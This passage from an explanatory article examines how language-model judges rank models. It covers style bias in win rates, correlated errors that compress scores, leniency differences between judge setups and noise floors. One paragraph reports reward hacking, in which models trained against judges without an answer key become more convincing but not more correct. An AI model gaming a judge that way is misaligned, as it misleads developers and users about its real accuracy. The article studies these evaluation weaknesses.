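The win-rate formula above assumes that judges guess when both answers are right or both are wrong. Suppose instead that model A has an advantage of b percentage points on those pairs because of its style, and that they make up a share t of all pairs. Then

A's win rate = 50 + g × (q − 0.5) + t × b.

Suppose t is 0.58, q is 0.8, and the less accurate model wins 60 percent of the pairs where both answers are right or both are wrong, so b is −10 for the more accurate model. Style then lowers the more accurate model's win rate by 5.8 points. If that model leads by 30 points in accuracy, it gains 9 points from correctness and wins 53.2 percent of comparisons. If it leads by 10 points, it gains only 3 and wins 47.2 percent, so the judge ranks the two models in the wrong order.

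The models Remeli and Hardt compared mostly differed widely in accuracy. On SimpleQA, the three weakest scored between 4.4 and 10.9 percent and the three strongest between 44.6 and 53.8. Feuer and Goldblum's team compared versions of the same small model whose knowledge scores differed by 1 or 2 points. Even if a perfect judge had compared them on knowledge questions, a 1.8-point difference would have moved the win rate by only 0.9 points, which a slight preference for one style could outweigh.

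Remeli and Hardt also removed models until every remaining pair differed by at least 1 point in accuracy, which dropped 22 percent of the models on average. When they put the removed models back for GSM8K, tau fell only from 0.85 to 0.82, but the number of misordered pairs rose from 26 of 351 to about 74 of 820. Most pairs among the 41 models were far apart in accuracy, so the overall tau is weak evidence of how well the judge orders neighbours on a leaderboard.

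Some of those errors may come from the accuracy ranking rather than the judge. For a model that scores 80 percent on GSM8K's 1,318 questions, the standard error is about 1 point, so accuracy can't reliably order such close models either.

Models of similar quality are also hard to distinguish in other kinds of evaluation. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) studied judges that score answers one at a time. Among ten frontier models, differences between models accounted for only 1.9 to 4.2 percent of the variation in scores on three of four test sets.

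The type of task also matters. Remeli and Hardt's judges had to pick the answer more likely to be correct, while Arena-Hard's judges are also told to consider helpfulness, concision and creativity. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a kappa of 0.84 on JudgeBench's objective labels and 0.51 on the more open-ended MT-Bench. Some of that gap arises because human preferences are a noisier standard. The same noise may partly explain the weaker match with voters' rankings in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*.

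Among ordinary models, polished answers tend to come from stronger models, so a judge that rewards polish often rewards accuracy indirectly. Training a model against a judge can break this link. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes such reward hacking with judges that have no answer key. Remeli and Hardt didn't test models trained to win comparisons, so their result is good evidence about ranking ordinary models on checkable tasks, but weaker evidence about a public leaderboard that developers optimise for.

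### Correct rankings with misleading scores

A judge can rank models correctly even when its scores are far from the truth. In the first formula above, the win rate depends only on the difference in accuracy. With a perfect judge, a model with 15 percent accuracy wins 55 percent of comparisons against one with 5 percent, and so does a model with 95 percent against one with 85 percent. The win rate therefore doesn't show whether both models are usually right or usually wrong.

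Gemma 3 27B's direct grades on SimpleQA ranked the models fairly well, with a tau of 0.67, but the scores themselves were far too high. Gemma marked 91.3 percent of attempted answers as correct, although even the best model was right only about half the time. The few answers it rejected came mostly from the weakest models. It marked 7.6 to 21.6 percent of answers from the three weakest models as incorrect, compared with 1.2 to 2.2 percent for the three strongest.

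Errors that models share can also compress the scores. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used each judge's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for marking other models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer. They underrated stronger models because they marked correct answers as wrong whenever their own were wrong.

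Suppose a judge answers 70 percent of questions correctly, weaker models miss every question that a stronger model misses, and two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Each candidate's score is the percentage of questions on which it agrees with the judge. A candidate with 50 percent accuracy scores 68, because out of 100 questions it agrees with the judge on 50 correct answers and on 18 of the 30 that both get wrong. A candidate with 90 percent accuracy scores 76. The order is right, but the 40-point gap in accuracy has shrunk to 8 points. A candidate with 95 percent accuracy would score only 73, below the one with 90 percent, so this judge can't reliably rank models that are much better than itself.

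Judges with similar accuracy can also make different kinds of errors. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), Ayyagari tested 60 combinations of judge model, prompt and settings on answers of known correctness. Accuracy ranged only from 92.7 to 98.3 percent, but changing the judge model shifted leniency by 23.2 points on average. More detailed prompts made judges stricter. One setup's score can therefore be a poor guide to another's, and Ayyagari concludes that MT-Bench scores from different studies are not comparable unless each study names its judge.

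Absolute scores are also a poor way to measure small improvements. *Ask Which, Not How Good* found noise floors of 0.41 to 1.24 points on a scale of 0 to 5, while the median improvement reported in published work was 0.28 points. It attributes this limit to scoring answers one at a time against a rubric, not to language-model judges in general.

To find out how often a model is right, a developer has to test it on questions with known answers. Kim and colleagues recommend using such questions to calibrate the error rate for every combination of judge and model, since a correction that works for one model may not work for another.
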